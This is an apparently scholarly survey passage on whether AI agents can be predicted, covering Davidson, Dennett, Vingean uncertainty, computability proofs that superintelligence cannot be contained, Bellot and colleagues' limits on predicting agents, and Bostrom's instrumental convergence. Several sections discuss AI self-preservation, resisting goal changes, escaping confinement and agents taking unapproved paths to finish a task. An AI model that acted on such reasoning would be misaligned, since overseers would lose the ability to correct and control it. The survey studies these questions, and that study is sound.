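Davidson's critics have mostly attacked the link he draws between thought and translatability. *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006) defends him against a thought experiment that Timothy Williamson published in 1987. Williamson thought it likely that cats have some simple thoughts but cannot think about complex numbers. He argued that creatures could evolve whose thoughts were as inaccessible to us as ours are to cats. These creatures, whom he imagined as Martians, might speak English and tell us that only their more childish expressions have English equivalents.

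Mantykoski replies that Williamson confuses intelligence, which comes in degrees, with rationality, which does not. If the Martians use their language to state truths, they could teach it to people by starting from shared surroundings and adding definitions. Many people would never learn it, just as many English speakers could never follow a research article on quantum chromodynamics even though it is in English. If the Martians' communication has nothing to do with stating truths, it isn't a language, and Davidson's thesis doesn't apply to it.

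This may rescue Davidson's theory of language, but it would not help anyone predict the Martians. A forecaster who will never master their concepts gains nothing from being able to learn them in principle. And if the Martians coordinated their plans by some means that was not a language, the plans would be no easier to foresee.

Nagel later accused Davidson of idealism, meaning the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. Edward (2009) says in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel failed to refute this view. Edward offers a different case against it and denies that there is good reason to attribute it to Davidson. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates when he infers that there are no alternative conceptual schemes from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages. If so, two speakers could translate each other and still have different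 conceptual schemes. Ludwig and his commentators have debated an argument that interpretation from scratch is impossible. If it is, Davidson cannot use the requirements of such interpretation to show what all minds must share.

### Predicting from beliefs and goals

Dennett turned the assumption of rationality into a method of prediction. He distinguished three stances an observer can take towards a system. From the physical stance, she applies the laws of nature to what the system is made of. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as its designer intended, as when she expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

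A chess computer can be easier to predict by assuming it plays to win than by examining how it works. Hardly anybody could predict its next move from the state of its circuits, and reading the program would be slow. But if only one move avoids losing its queen, a competent player will expect that move. The prediction doesn't require the computer to have experiences, or the player to share them.

To show that the method picks out something real, Dennett imagined a Martian who could predict what people will do using only physics. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and a human listening to her side of the conversation learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour and that she wants him to pick up some wine. The listener predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction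 only by calculating the paths of a huge number of particles, and has no idea how the human did it so quickly.

The intentional stance requires less likeness between observer and system than simulation does, because the observer has to get the system's information and goals roughly right but needn't assume that it thinks as she does. She may even be able to predict the result without predicting the moves, like a beginner who knows that a grandmaster will beat her. When the system is more capable than the observer, this combination of a predictable result and unpredictable moves is called Vingean uncertainty.

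The intentional stance fails when the system is not rational in the way the observer assumes. Dennett discussed a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. No sensible set of beliefs and wishes explains the missing two cents. To predict his next error, a customer would have to know how he subtracts, which means taking the design stance. Language models make such mistakes too. Liu and Ding instructed Centaur which letter to answer with, and an observer taking the intentional stance would have expected it to follow the instruction, but it often did not.

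A different problem arises when nobody knows what the system wants. We can guess at an animal's goals because evolution has favoured animals that find food and avoid danger, and we know a chess computer's goal from the rules of chess. Developers of an AI agent know which behaviour they rewarded, but they may not know what the agent has learned to pursue. An observer can always find beliefs and desires that fit what the agent has already done, but these are useful only if they predict something the observer would otherwise have missed. Dennett's example was a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. We would learn nothing new about the lectern from that description.

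### Concepts that only a machine uses

Dennett and Davidson both start with what a system does or says. A further question is whether a machine's words and internal states mean what the corresponding human ones mean. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, approach this question through externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and history. For example, a woman who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when she says "elm", because she learned the word from a community that uses it for those trees.

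*Making AI Intelligible* opens with the example of Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application. Suppose a program has rated her a high risk. The rating might be about her chance of failing to repay, or about something that went with failure to repay in the training data, such as her address. On an externalist view, nobody could tell which by examining only the program's internals, because what the rating is about also depends on how the program was trained and how the bank uses its ratings.

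The bank's staff could learn to predict the ratings without settling the question, as long as conditions stayed the same. If a large employer then moved into Lucie's district, a rating that followed people's ability to repay should improve, but one that followed addresses would not. To predict the effect, a forecaster would need to know what the rating responds to. A tester could find that out without a theory of meaning, by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the address.

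According to a review in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Making AI Intelligible* took as its premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider the possibility that they do not, and ask how people could then communicate with the AI. Eklund discusses content separately from metasemantics, the study of what gives words their meanings, because a machine could be unlike us in one and not the other. For example, a bank's program might acquire the human concept of risk by a route no human ever took. Much of this work is speculative, and *Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* is largely exploratory, according to its abstract.

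Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose looking for alien concepts inside language models. They define a xeno-representation as an internal distinction that a model uses and for which people have no adequate concept. Let M be the set of all distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. Let H be the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own, such as refusal, sentiment or truth. The xeno-representations are whatever is left:

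X = M \ H

The definition leaves open whether X has any members. To show that it could, Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. Let Z be the set of states a model can be in at some point in its computation. Any subset of Z counts as a property, because it separates the states inside it from those outside. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet, so we can list all descriptions, shortest first, as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. Mathematicians call a set countable if its members fit in such a list.

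If the numbers inside the model could take any value on a continuous scale, Z would be infinite. Georg Cantor proved that the subsets of an infinite set do not fit in a list. His method was to construct a subset that any proposed list leaves out. Take the descriptions that pick out properties, choose a different state sₙ for each description dₙ, and let

D = {sₙ : sₙ does not have the property that dₙ describes}

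D differs from the first described property in whether s₁ has it, from the second in whether s₂ has it, and so on down the list. No description on the list picks out D, so some properties have no finite description in that language.

Real computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the set of states Z is finite. If Z has N states, it has 2^N properties, because a property is a subset of Z and each state can be in or out of that subset. For example, three units that are each on or off have 8 joint states and 256 properties. We could describe any property by listing its states, but for a large model most of the lists would be far too long for anyone to write.

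The arithmetic is right, but it counts every distinction a system could make, and nearly all of these are distinctions that no system makes. A digital thermostat that stores the temperature as ten binary digits has 1,024 states and therefore 2^1,024 properties, a number 309 digits long. The thermostat uses only one of them, whether the reading is below the chosen temperature, and anybody can predict when the heating will come on. The same count applies to human brains, so if it made a mind unpredictable, people would be as unpredictable as any machine.

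Prediction also doesn't usually require an exact description. Most lengths on a continuous scale have no finite description either, but carpenters can still measure tables accurately enough. An approximate account of the distinctions that affect a model's behaviour might also be good enough, although a small error could matter if the behaviour changed abruptly at some boundary.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary. They count an internal structure as a representation only if it reliably follows some regularity and takes part in the model's computation. Whether trained models contain xeno-representations is therefore an empirical question, and the paper's examples are hypothetical. One imagined structure, the "echoid", makes distant parts of a text more likely to share a feature of spelling. According to the paper, people could describe the echoid completely once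 they had found it, which seems to place it in H. Another example is the point halfway between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A halfway point exists between any two sets of coordinates, so this one is of interest only if the model behaves consistently there.

The paper suggests that researchers might have missed real cases because many of their methods start from a human label. Researchers collect examples of refusal, for instance, and look for the internal pattern that goes with it, so they naturally find patterns that people can name. Finding only familiar patterns is therefore weaker evidence that no unfamiliar ones exist, though this bias in the methods doesn't show that they do. Research on communication between artificial agents comes closer to showing that. In one study that the paper cites, Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that agents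 could develop codes that worked almost perfectly for their task but were hard for people to interpret.

The most useful part of the proposal for prediction is its distinction between locating a representation and saying what it means. Researchers have located one when they can find the same structure again, record when it is active, change it and get stable effects. Suppose that Z_ξ is a candidate structure and Y is something measurable, such as whether the model refuses a request. The test is whether shifting the structure by an amount δ changes the probabilities of Y:

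P(Y | do(Z_ξ = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z_ξ = z))

The "do" means researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They also have to compare the result with the effects of equally large random changes, since almost any disturbance may alter what a model writes.

If a structure passes this test, researchers can use it to predict the model's behaviour even if nobody can put its meaning into words. A follower of Davidson could object that a state nobody can interpret has no meaning and merely causes behaviour, but the prediction would be the same. Without a description of what the structure means, though, researchers have no quick way to guess where else it will matter. If they know that a structure relates to refusal, for example, they can think of new requests that are likely to activate it. Otherwise they have to try many inputs and may miss the important one.

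### Thoughts without a shared background

Even with a complete dictionary of a machine's concepts, people might not be able to predict what the machine would do with them. One argument for this is a dilemma about AI that can do nearly everything people can. If such a system works internally much as people do, its developers can probably enlarge and improve it quickly, because a humanlike mind would benefit greatly from more memory, more speed and instant access to other minds' ideas. If it works differently, people cannot rely on their familiarity with human minds to see what it is trying to do.

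The second half of the dilemma matters directly for prediction. A thought has consequences only in combination with the rest of the mind. One person can predict what another will do with a coffee cup because cups play about the same part in both their lives and similar mental processes turn the sight of a cup into plans and actions. Nobody can yet describe those processes fully, and people understand them mainly by having them. If a machine's abilities came from different processes, an observer might recognise one of its thoughts and still be wrong about what would follow from it.

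Suppose an agent has an internal state that responds to unfinished work. In a person, noticing unfinished work goes along with tiredness, other commitments and a sense of when to stop for the day. The agent may have none of these, so an observer who correctly labelled the state might still be surprised by how long the agent kept working.

Long observation would reveal regularities in the agent's behaviour, but according to the argument, these would be shallow and would tend to fail when the agent faced a new kind of problem. When a person faces a new problem, observers can often predict what they will do by simulating their thinking, but this does not work for a mind that runs on different processes.

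Training on human text partly answers the dilemma. Pierucci and colleagues expect a language model's representations to overlap heavily with human concepts, because people's writing and preferences shape both stages of training. The persona account of Marks and his co-authors goes further, holding that a model also learns how a human character's beliefs and aims fit together. The dilemma allows for cases between its two extremes, and current language models seem to be among them.

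But writing records the results of human thought much better than the processes behind it. A model could learn to produce the same sentences by different means, and the difference might show only in situations the writing did not cover. The overlap is therefore a better basis for predicting a model in familiar situations than in new ones. It also becomes a weaker basis as developers add training that rewards success at a task, because such training can favour useful internal distinctions whether or not people share them.

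Some constraints apply to all minds, however they work. A valid proof is valid whoever produces it, and two parties that want to cooperate need some way of coordinating. The dilemma's proponents can accept these exceptions, but the constraints don't determine what a machine will try to prove or what it will cooperate to achieve. Predicting that would require an explicit theory of the particular machine. The argument gives reasons to expect such a theory to be hard to find, since people have struggled to describe even human thinking explicitly. It does not show that finding one is impossible, and it compares people's familiarity with their own minds mainly with passive observation of a machine, rather than with experiments on it.

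## Formal arguments about predicting a smarter or differently built agent

People may also fail to predict an agent because it is more capable than they are, even if it closely resembles them. Vinge (1993) made the boldest claim of this kind in *Technological Singularity*. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and thought that "our old models must be discarded" when it did. He reported that writers of realistic science fiction already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He had once tried to write a story about such a mind, but the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that nobody could write such a story.

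Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind would think like a person but much faster, while a strongly superhuman one would differ as much from a person as a person does from a dog. In principle, an observer could simulate a weakly superhuman mind because it would think as she does, but this likeness alone would not make it predictable in practice. If it ran a million times faster than her own mind, she would need nearly two years to work through one minute of its thought.

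Vinge still predicted that people would fail to confine such minds and that the minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes two replies that go further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more intelligent than any person, to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would at least let us exclude some futures. These forecasts are speculative, but they show that we can have reasons to expect some results rather than others without knowing in detail what an agent will do.

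### Predictable results and unpredictable moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, defended a narrower view than Vinge's. He considered a chess game between Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky played too badly to tell their moves apart. If he had to guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov was the better player affected only his forecast of who would win.

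Chess ratings put numbers on such forecasts. In the Elo system, if players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, A's expected score in a game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. The expected score is 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91, for a player rated 400 points above the opponent, and 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99, for one rated 800 points above. A beginner who knows only the two ratings can therefore forecast the result more confidently as the gap widens. But the formula doesn't include the position on the board, so it can't help her or the weaker player predict the next move.

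Vingean uncertainty, the uncertainty you have about what a smarter agent will do, differs from uncertainty about something random. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, and it has 20 legal moves. You have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 per cent chance. Now suppose a program that picks moves at random replaces it. Your forecast of the next move is the same, but you now expect to win instead of lose. You expected to lose to Deep Blue because you knew it was trying to win and was good at chess, and your forecasts of its individual moves don't capture that knowledge.

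Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* thought this was unremarkable. One pointed out that a pinball's path is hard to calculate, but everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another compared Kasparov to a thermostat, since anyone can predict that a room will stay at 20 degrees without knowing when the heating will come on. The pinball is a poor comparison, because someone who knew the chances of each bounce could work out where the ball would end up, whereas the chances you gave to each chess move were the same for Deep Blue and the random program. The thermostat is a better comparison, because it varies its actions to produce a steady result, and people can predict the temperature without being built like a thermostat.

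This kind of forecast requires knowing the agent's goal. Yudkowsky could predict the result because he knew what Kasparov wanted "within the confines of the chess board". If Kasparov had taken a bribe to lose, a forecast based on the players' ratings would have been wrong. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport if the friend knows the way and wants him to catch his flight.

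They also require a bounded setting. The rules of chess limit what a player can do, and only the result counts. The forecast about the airport doesn't cover whether the friend will speed past a school on the way, which matters to other people even if the passenger catches his flight. An AI agent with access to a company's computers may have many ways to finish a task, including some that the company would have forbidden if it had thought of them. Yampolskiy argues that most paths to any desirable state are unsafe. He doesn't say how to count paths, but one unsafe path is enough to cause trouble if the agent takes it.

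### Why nobody can foresee every move of a better player

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that moves become harder to predict as a player improves, which the Elo formula does not show. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would play in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot foresee all of its moves. Its programmers gave up that ability when they made it a better player than they were. The principle doesn't apply to games that people can play perfectly, such as noughts and crosses, because no program can outplay them there.

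The argument still allows a good deal of prediction. A weaker player can foresee a stronger player's obvious moves. A reader of the Arbital page pointed out that someone could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and find its exact move. This would take far too long, but the player could run the same program under the same conditions on a second computer and find the move in minutes.

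Vinge's principle matters most to people designing an agent more capable than themselves. They have to approve the design without knowing what the agent will do in each case. They can still try to establish general facts about it, such as that it will take only actions it expects to serve a particular goal. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could tell that it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible sequences of moves and chose among them.

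In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) considered the whole range of an agent's strategies instead of its next move. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, since she knows it won't reach out and knock the pieces over. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use facts people don't know, so that they would not recognise its plan as good even if they saw it. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but would not have recognised a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to do it.

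A program that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to explore. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description.

How much an agent can surprise people also depends on how well they understand the domain it acts in. People know enough chemistry to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. They know much less about human psychology, and others have often surprised them by finding ways to exploit it. It is therefore harder to predict what an agent could achieve through persuasion than through chemistry.

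Yampolskiy turned the argument about moves into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, and so would be as intelligent as it. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

A person would have to predict all of a superintelligence's decisions to match its intelligence, so Yampolskiy's proof excludes only perfect prediction. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists a journal version of the paper with a subtitle that limits the claim to "accurately predicting all actions". The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have reached it independently, which is often false. A clerk who has typed a general's orders knows where the army will march tomorrow, though he could not have planned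 the campaign. Similarly, someone can run a copy of an AI system to predict its decisions without being able to reach them independently. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict a superintelligence better than chance. He concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible, but that people can still make AI safer.

### What computability theory rules out

Computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve, seems to offer an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's intelligence. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) begins with Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case. Suppose one could. We could then write a contrary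 program that reads the text of any program, uses the solver to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem. Let Harm(R, D) be a test that always says correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people. Now take any program T with any input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

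1. It runs T on I, without any contact with the outside world.
2. It does something that harms people.

The new program will reach its second step only if T stops. Harm would therefore return "yes" for the new program exactly when T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such test can exist.

Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs behave a certain way and others do not, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. This applies even to simple questions, such as whether a program accepts exactly one password.

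These theorems rule out a single method that is always right about every program, but people can still be right about a particular one. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will obviously stop. The theorems also don't rule out a method that sometimes answers "don't know". An operator could run only the programs that such a method cleared, but would then refuse many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they count a machine as containable only if the control system lets it act whenever it would do no harm. Their proof also needs programs that can run for any length of time. Someone who knows what inputs an agent will receive can predict its next thousand steps by running a copy for a thousand steps.

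Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, the busy beaver, shows the difference between solving one case and solving all cases. Among very simple machines with a given number of internal states, a busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, but the five-state case has been solved. When the paper came out in 2016, nobody had been able to prove whether about 40 of the five-state machines would stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed a proof that no five-state machine stops after more than 47,176,870 steps, the number taken by a machine that two researchers had found in 1989. The proof came 35 years after that discovery, even though these machines are far simpler than any AI system.

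Engineers can prove that some safety-critical programs are correct, such as those used in train scheduling, by restricting how they write the programs and what inputs the programs accept. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that these restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from dealing with problems such as epidemics and poverty, because it would need the state of the world as input. But they note that people use their phones every day without proof that opening an application won't start a nuclear war. They leave open whether anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence without proof.

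The argument from computability applies to people as well as machines. Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and eraser who strictly follows instructions can carry out any program. Given unlimited time and paper, a man could decide to rob a bank if a certain calculation ever finished, and no general method could determine in every such case whether he would rob it. This limit does not prevent ordinary prediction, and a bank manager can still predict what nearly all her customers will do.

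We can sometimes predict a system's broad behaviour even when the quickest way we have to find its exact state is to run it. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some automata with no known shortcut to their exact state still follow simpler, predictable rules when an observer treats groups of cells as units and ignores the details inside them.

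### Predicting new decisions from observed ones

In practice, a forecaster usually wants to know what one particular agent will do in a new situation, given what it has done before. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much she can conclude. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind, in effect give Dennett's intentional stance a mathematical form. They make four assumptions:

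- The agent behaves as if it had an internal model of causes and effects in its surroundings.
- It chooses whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to that model.
- It is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed it.
- The observer can see its decisions and their results, including the utility, but not the model.

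Suppose that the environment then changes in some way σ. The agent's preference gap between two decisions, d and d*, is the difference between the utilities it expects from them after the change:

Δ = E[Y | do(σ, d)] − E[Y | do(σ, d*)]

Here Y is the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expectations come from the agent's own model. If Δ is positive, the agent prefers d. Usually several models fit everything the observer has seen, and they may give different values of Δ. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision whichever of these models the agent has. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one.

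Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. A patient's blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1, and the outcome, Y, is 1 if good and 0 if bad. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer cannot tell apart. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The table gives the outcomes with treatments 0 and 1, in that order. It shows the outcomes in training first, followed by two different models' predictions for patients on the drug.

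| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | On the drug, model A | On the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. They also agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was 1 to begin with. They disagree about the other three types, because nobody has seen those patients with a blood pressure of 1. An AI with model A would give treatment 1 to patients on the drug, and an AI with model B would give them treatment 0. The observer cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has.

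In training, patients with a blood pressure of 1 who did well made up 0.4 of all patients under treatment 1 and 0.2 under treatment 0, a lead of 0.2 for treatment 1. The other 0.6 of patients could shift this comparison by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the preference gap in favour of treatment 1 is between −0.4 and 0.8. Because the gap could be positive or negative, she cannot rule out either treatment.

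In a simple case like this, where the agent knows nothing else about the patient, she can rule out a decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Y=1, Z=z) − P_d*(Y=1, Z=z) > 1 − P_d*(Z=z)

The left side is the lead she has observed for d, and the right side is the share of cases she has not observed under the new condition. If four fifths of the patients had started with a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 had led by 0.4 among them, the gap would have been between 0.2 and 0.6, so the AI would have chosen treatment 1 whichever model it had.

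Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range, because fewer models will fit everything it has done. But if the observer and the agent know only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule anything out from past behaviour. Data on the new patients can help. For example, if 90 per cent of them have a blood pressure of 1, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least −0.55, whereas it could be as low as −1 if nobody knows anything about the change.

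Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. For patients on the second drug, the lowest possible gap falls from −0.4 to about −0.55 if the AI's beliefs may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The AI may also have learned to pursue something other than the outcome its developers measure. If the two agree in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the measured outcome is good, the lowest possible gap is −0.64. If nobody knows how they are related, it is −1, and the observer can learn nothing from the AI's behaviour about what it will do. Even under the original assumptions, an observer could not answer some questions from behaviour alone, such as whether the AI believes that a patient would have done better as a member of another group.

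These limits apply to people who only watch an agent. The hospital could instead test the medical AI on simulated patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. The limits would also apply to a human doctor, but a colleague might still predict the doctor's choice correctly, because they trained at similar medical schools and probably share a view of how the drug works. This similarity reduces the number of models the colleague has to consider. Other information about an agent's model can do the same. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of which causes the model leaves out can tighten the bounds.

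It is less clear how well the theorems fit language models, which may not consistently maximise anything. Bellot and colleagues allow for an agent that notices only differences in utility above some threshold λ, in which case the lead on the left side of the inequality must exceed the right side by more than λ. This covers an agent that ignores small losses but not one that makes arbitrary mistakes, like the boy in Dennett's example who gave the wrong change for lemonade.

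### Three grounds for predicting a superintelligence

An observer who has never seen an agent act may still be able to predict some of its behavior from how it came to exist and what almost any goal would require. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any combination of intelligence level and final goal is possible. If the thesis is right, people should not expect a superintelligence to share their motives just because it is intelligent. It might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom denies that this makes it unpredictable, and he gives three grounds for prediction.

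One basis for predicting an agent's behavior is the competence of its designers. If they can give the agent a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that it will be more resourceful the more intelligent it is. This basis is weak for today's language models, because their developers cannot be sure what goals training has produced.

An agent might also inherit its motives from people, and this is the only one of the three grounds that depends on likeness to people. Bostrom had in mind a detailed digital copy of a human brain, which might keep some of the original person's motives even after its abilities were enhanced. He warned that the copying or the enhancement could corrupt those motives. A weaker inference of the same kind may apply to language models, because they learn from human writing, though they are not copies of brains.

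The remaining ground for prediction is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals may have reasons to pursue the same means. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal, because an agent with a new goal would stop working toward the old one. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help with most goals. Predictions based on this thesis should improve as agents become more capable, because the agents will be better at recognising what would help them.

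Bostrom acknowledged exceptions to his instrumental convergence thesis. An agent might change its own goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or forgo knowledge that wasn't worth the effort of acquiring. We also can't predict specific actions from the thesis, because a superintelligence might acquire resources by a method nobody has thought of. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher says convergence makes such an agent only "slightly more predictable".

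In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom assumes too quickly that if something would be useful to have, it would be rational to pursue. Most people could do more of what they want if they had a billion pounds, but few try to make a billion, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and improve its own intelligence, since that would delay the milk. Bostrom had argued that even an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources forever to check and recheck its count, provided that it didn't have to give up anything else that mattered to it. Whether that condition holds depends on what else the agent wants.

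Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. In a single decision, for any two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, however, some are more likely than others to be her favourite. If Gallow assumes that the strengths of her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of values that an option A might have for her is proportional to

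‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability that A will lead to outcome W. This is 1 if the outcome is certain, about 0.71 if two outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.32 if ten are. When an option could lead to many outcomes, good and bad ones tend to cancel out, so its average value is seldom extreme. Sia is therefore more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance, though such an option is also more likely to be the one she would like least. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three options, the probabilities that she will choose each of them are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

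He also finds that Sia tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom expected, and to make choices that give her more choices later. But he finds no general tendency to preserve her life, improve her intelligence, develop technology or acquire resources. For example, if Sia's survival would make the future very uncertain, an option that ended her life might leave less to chance.

One critic replied that Gallow's models contain no actions like those on Bostrom's list, so they cannot show that agents would avoid such actions. This criticism is strongest against his results about single decisions. Resources are useful mainly because they let an agent do more later, and an agent that will never make another decision has no use for them. When Gallow considers a series of decisions, he does find that agents tend towards having more choices, but he argues that this differs from seeking power or resources.

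It is also unrealistic to assume that a trained agent's desires are random. Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, but he thinks it reasonable to expect that training an agent for a task would make it more likely to want to do it. A forecaster would then need to know which goals the training favoured, what options the agent had for achieving them and what it would give up by choosing each one. Evidence about whether existing systems seek power or protect themselves would help her more than a calculation over every possible desire.

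## Experiments in which people predict what an AI will do

The observers in these formal arguments draw every conclusion their evidence allows. Ordinary users have less evidence and less patience, but they still have to decide what an AI system can do and whether to rely on it. Researchers have asked people to predict what a system will get right, which option it will choose or how it will answer the next question, and then compared their predictions with what it did.

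### Why people see minds in machines

Heider and Simmel's participants saw motives in moving shapes, though they had only the movements to go on. In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that make people more likely to anthropomorphise something. People know more about humans than about anything else, so this knowledge comes to mind first. They want to understand and predict the things around them, and treating those things as human is a quick way to try. They may also want company. The theory implies that people anthropomorphise erratic machines more than reliable ones. For example, a driver may be more likely to plead with a car that starts only on some mornings than with one that starts every morning.

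*Position* (2024), which criticises exaggerated claims about AI, argues that experts anthropomorphise AI too. They face pressure to show that they understand AI, and seeing human traits in a system makes it seem easier to understand. The paper accepts that people may predict a chatbot better if they compare it with themselves.

In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the minds of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel things like hunger, fear and pain, and agency is the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself. Participants credited the robot with some agency but hardly any experience. People can therefore predict a machine's behavior from the plans they attribute to it while denying that it feels anything, which is consistent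 with Dennett's intentional stance.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people see minds in AI systems and also act on what those systems suggest. Mistakes about a chatbot's mind can therefore matter more than thinking a car is stubborn, because people may ask the chatbot for medical advice.

### Guessing which questions a model will get right

People who give work to a language model have to guess what it can do from the little they have seen it do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make this guess the human generalisation function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), which is how strongly, from 0 to 1, a person who has seen model f's answer to question x′ believes that f will answer another question x correctly. For example, someone who sees a model solve a college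 physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics but learn nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

Vafa and his co-authors measured this function with an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Participants did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. MMLU covers academic and practical subjects such as mathematics and law, and BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks its makers chose to be difficult for models. The survey produced 18,972 judgements.

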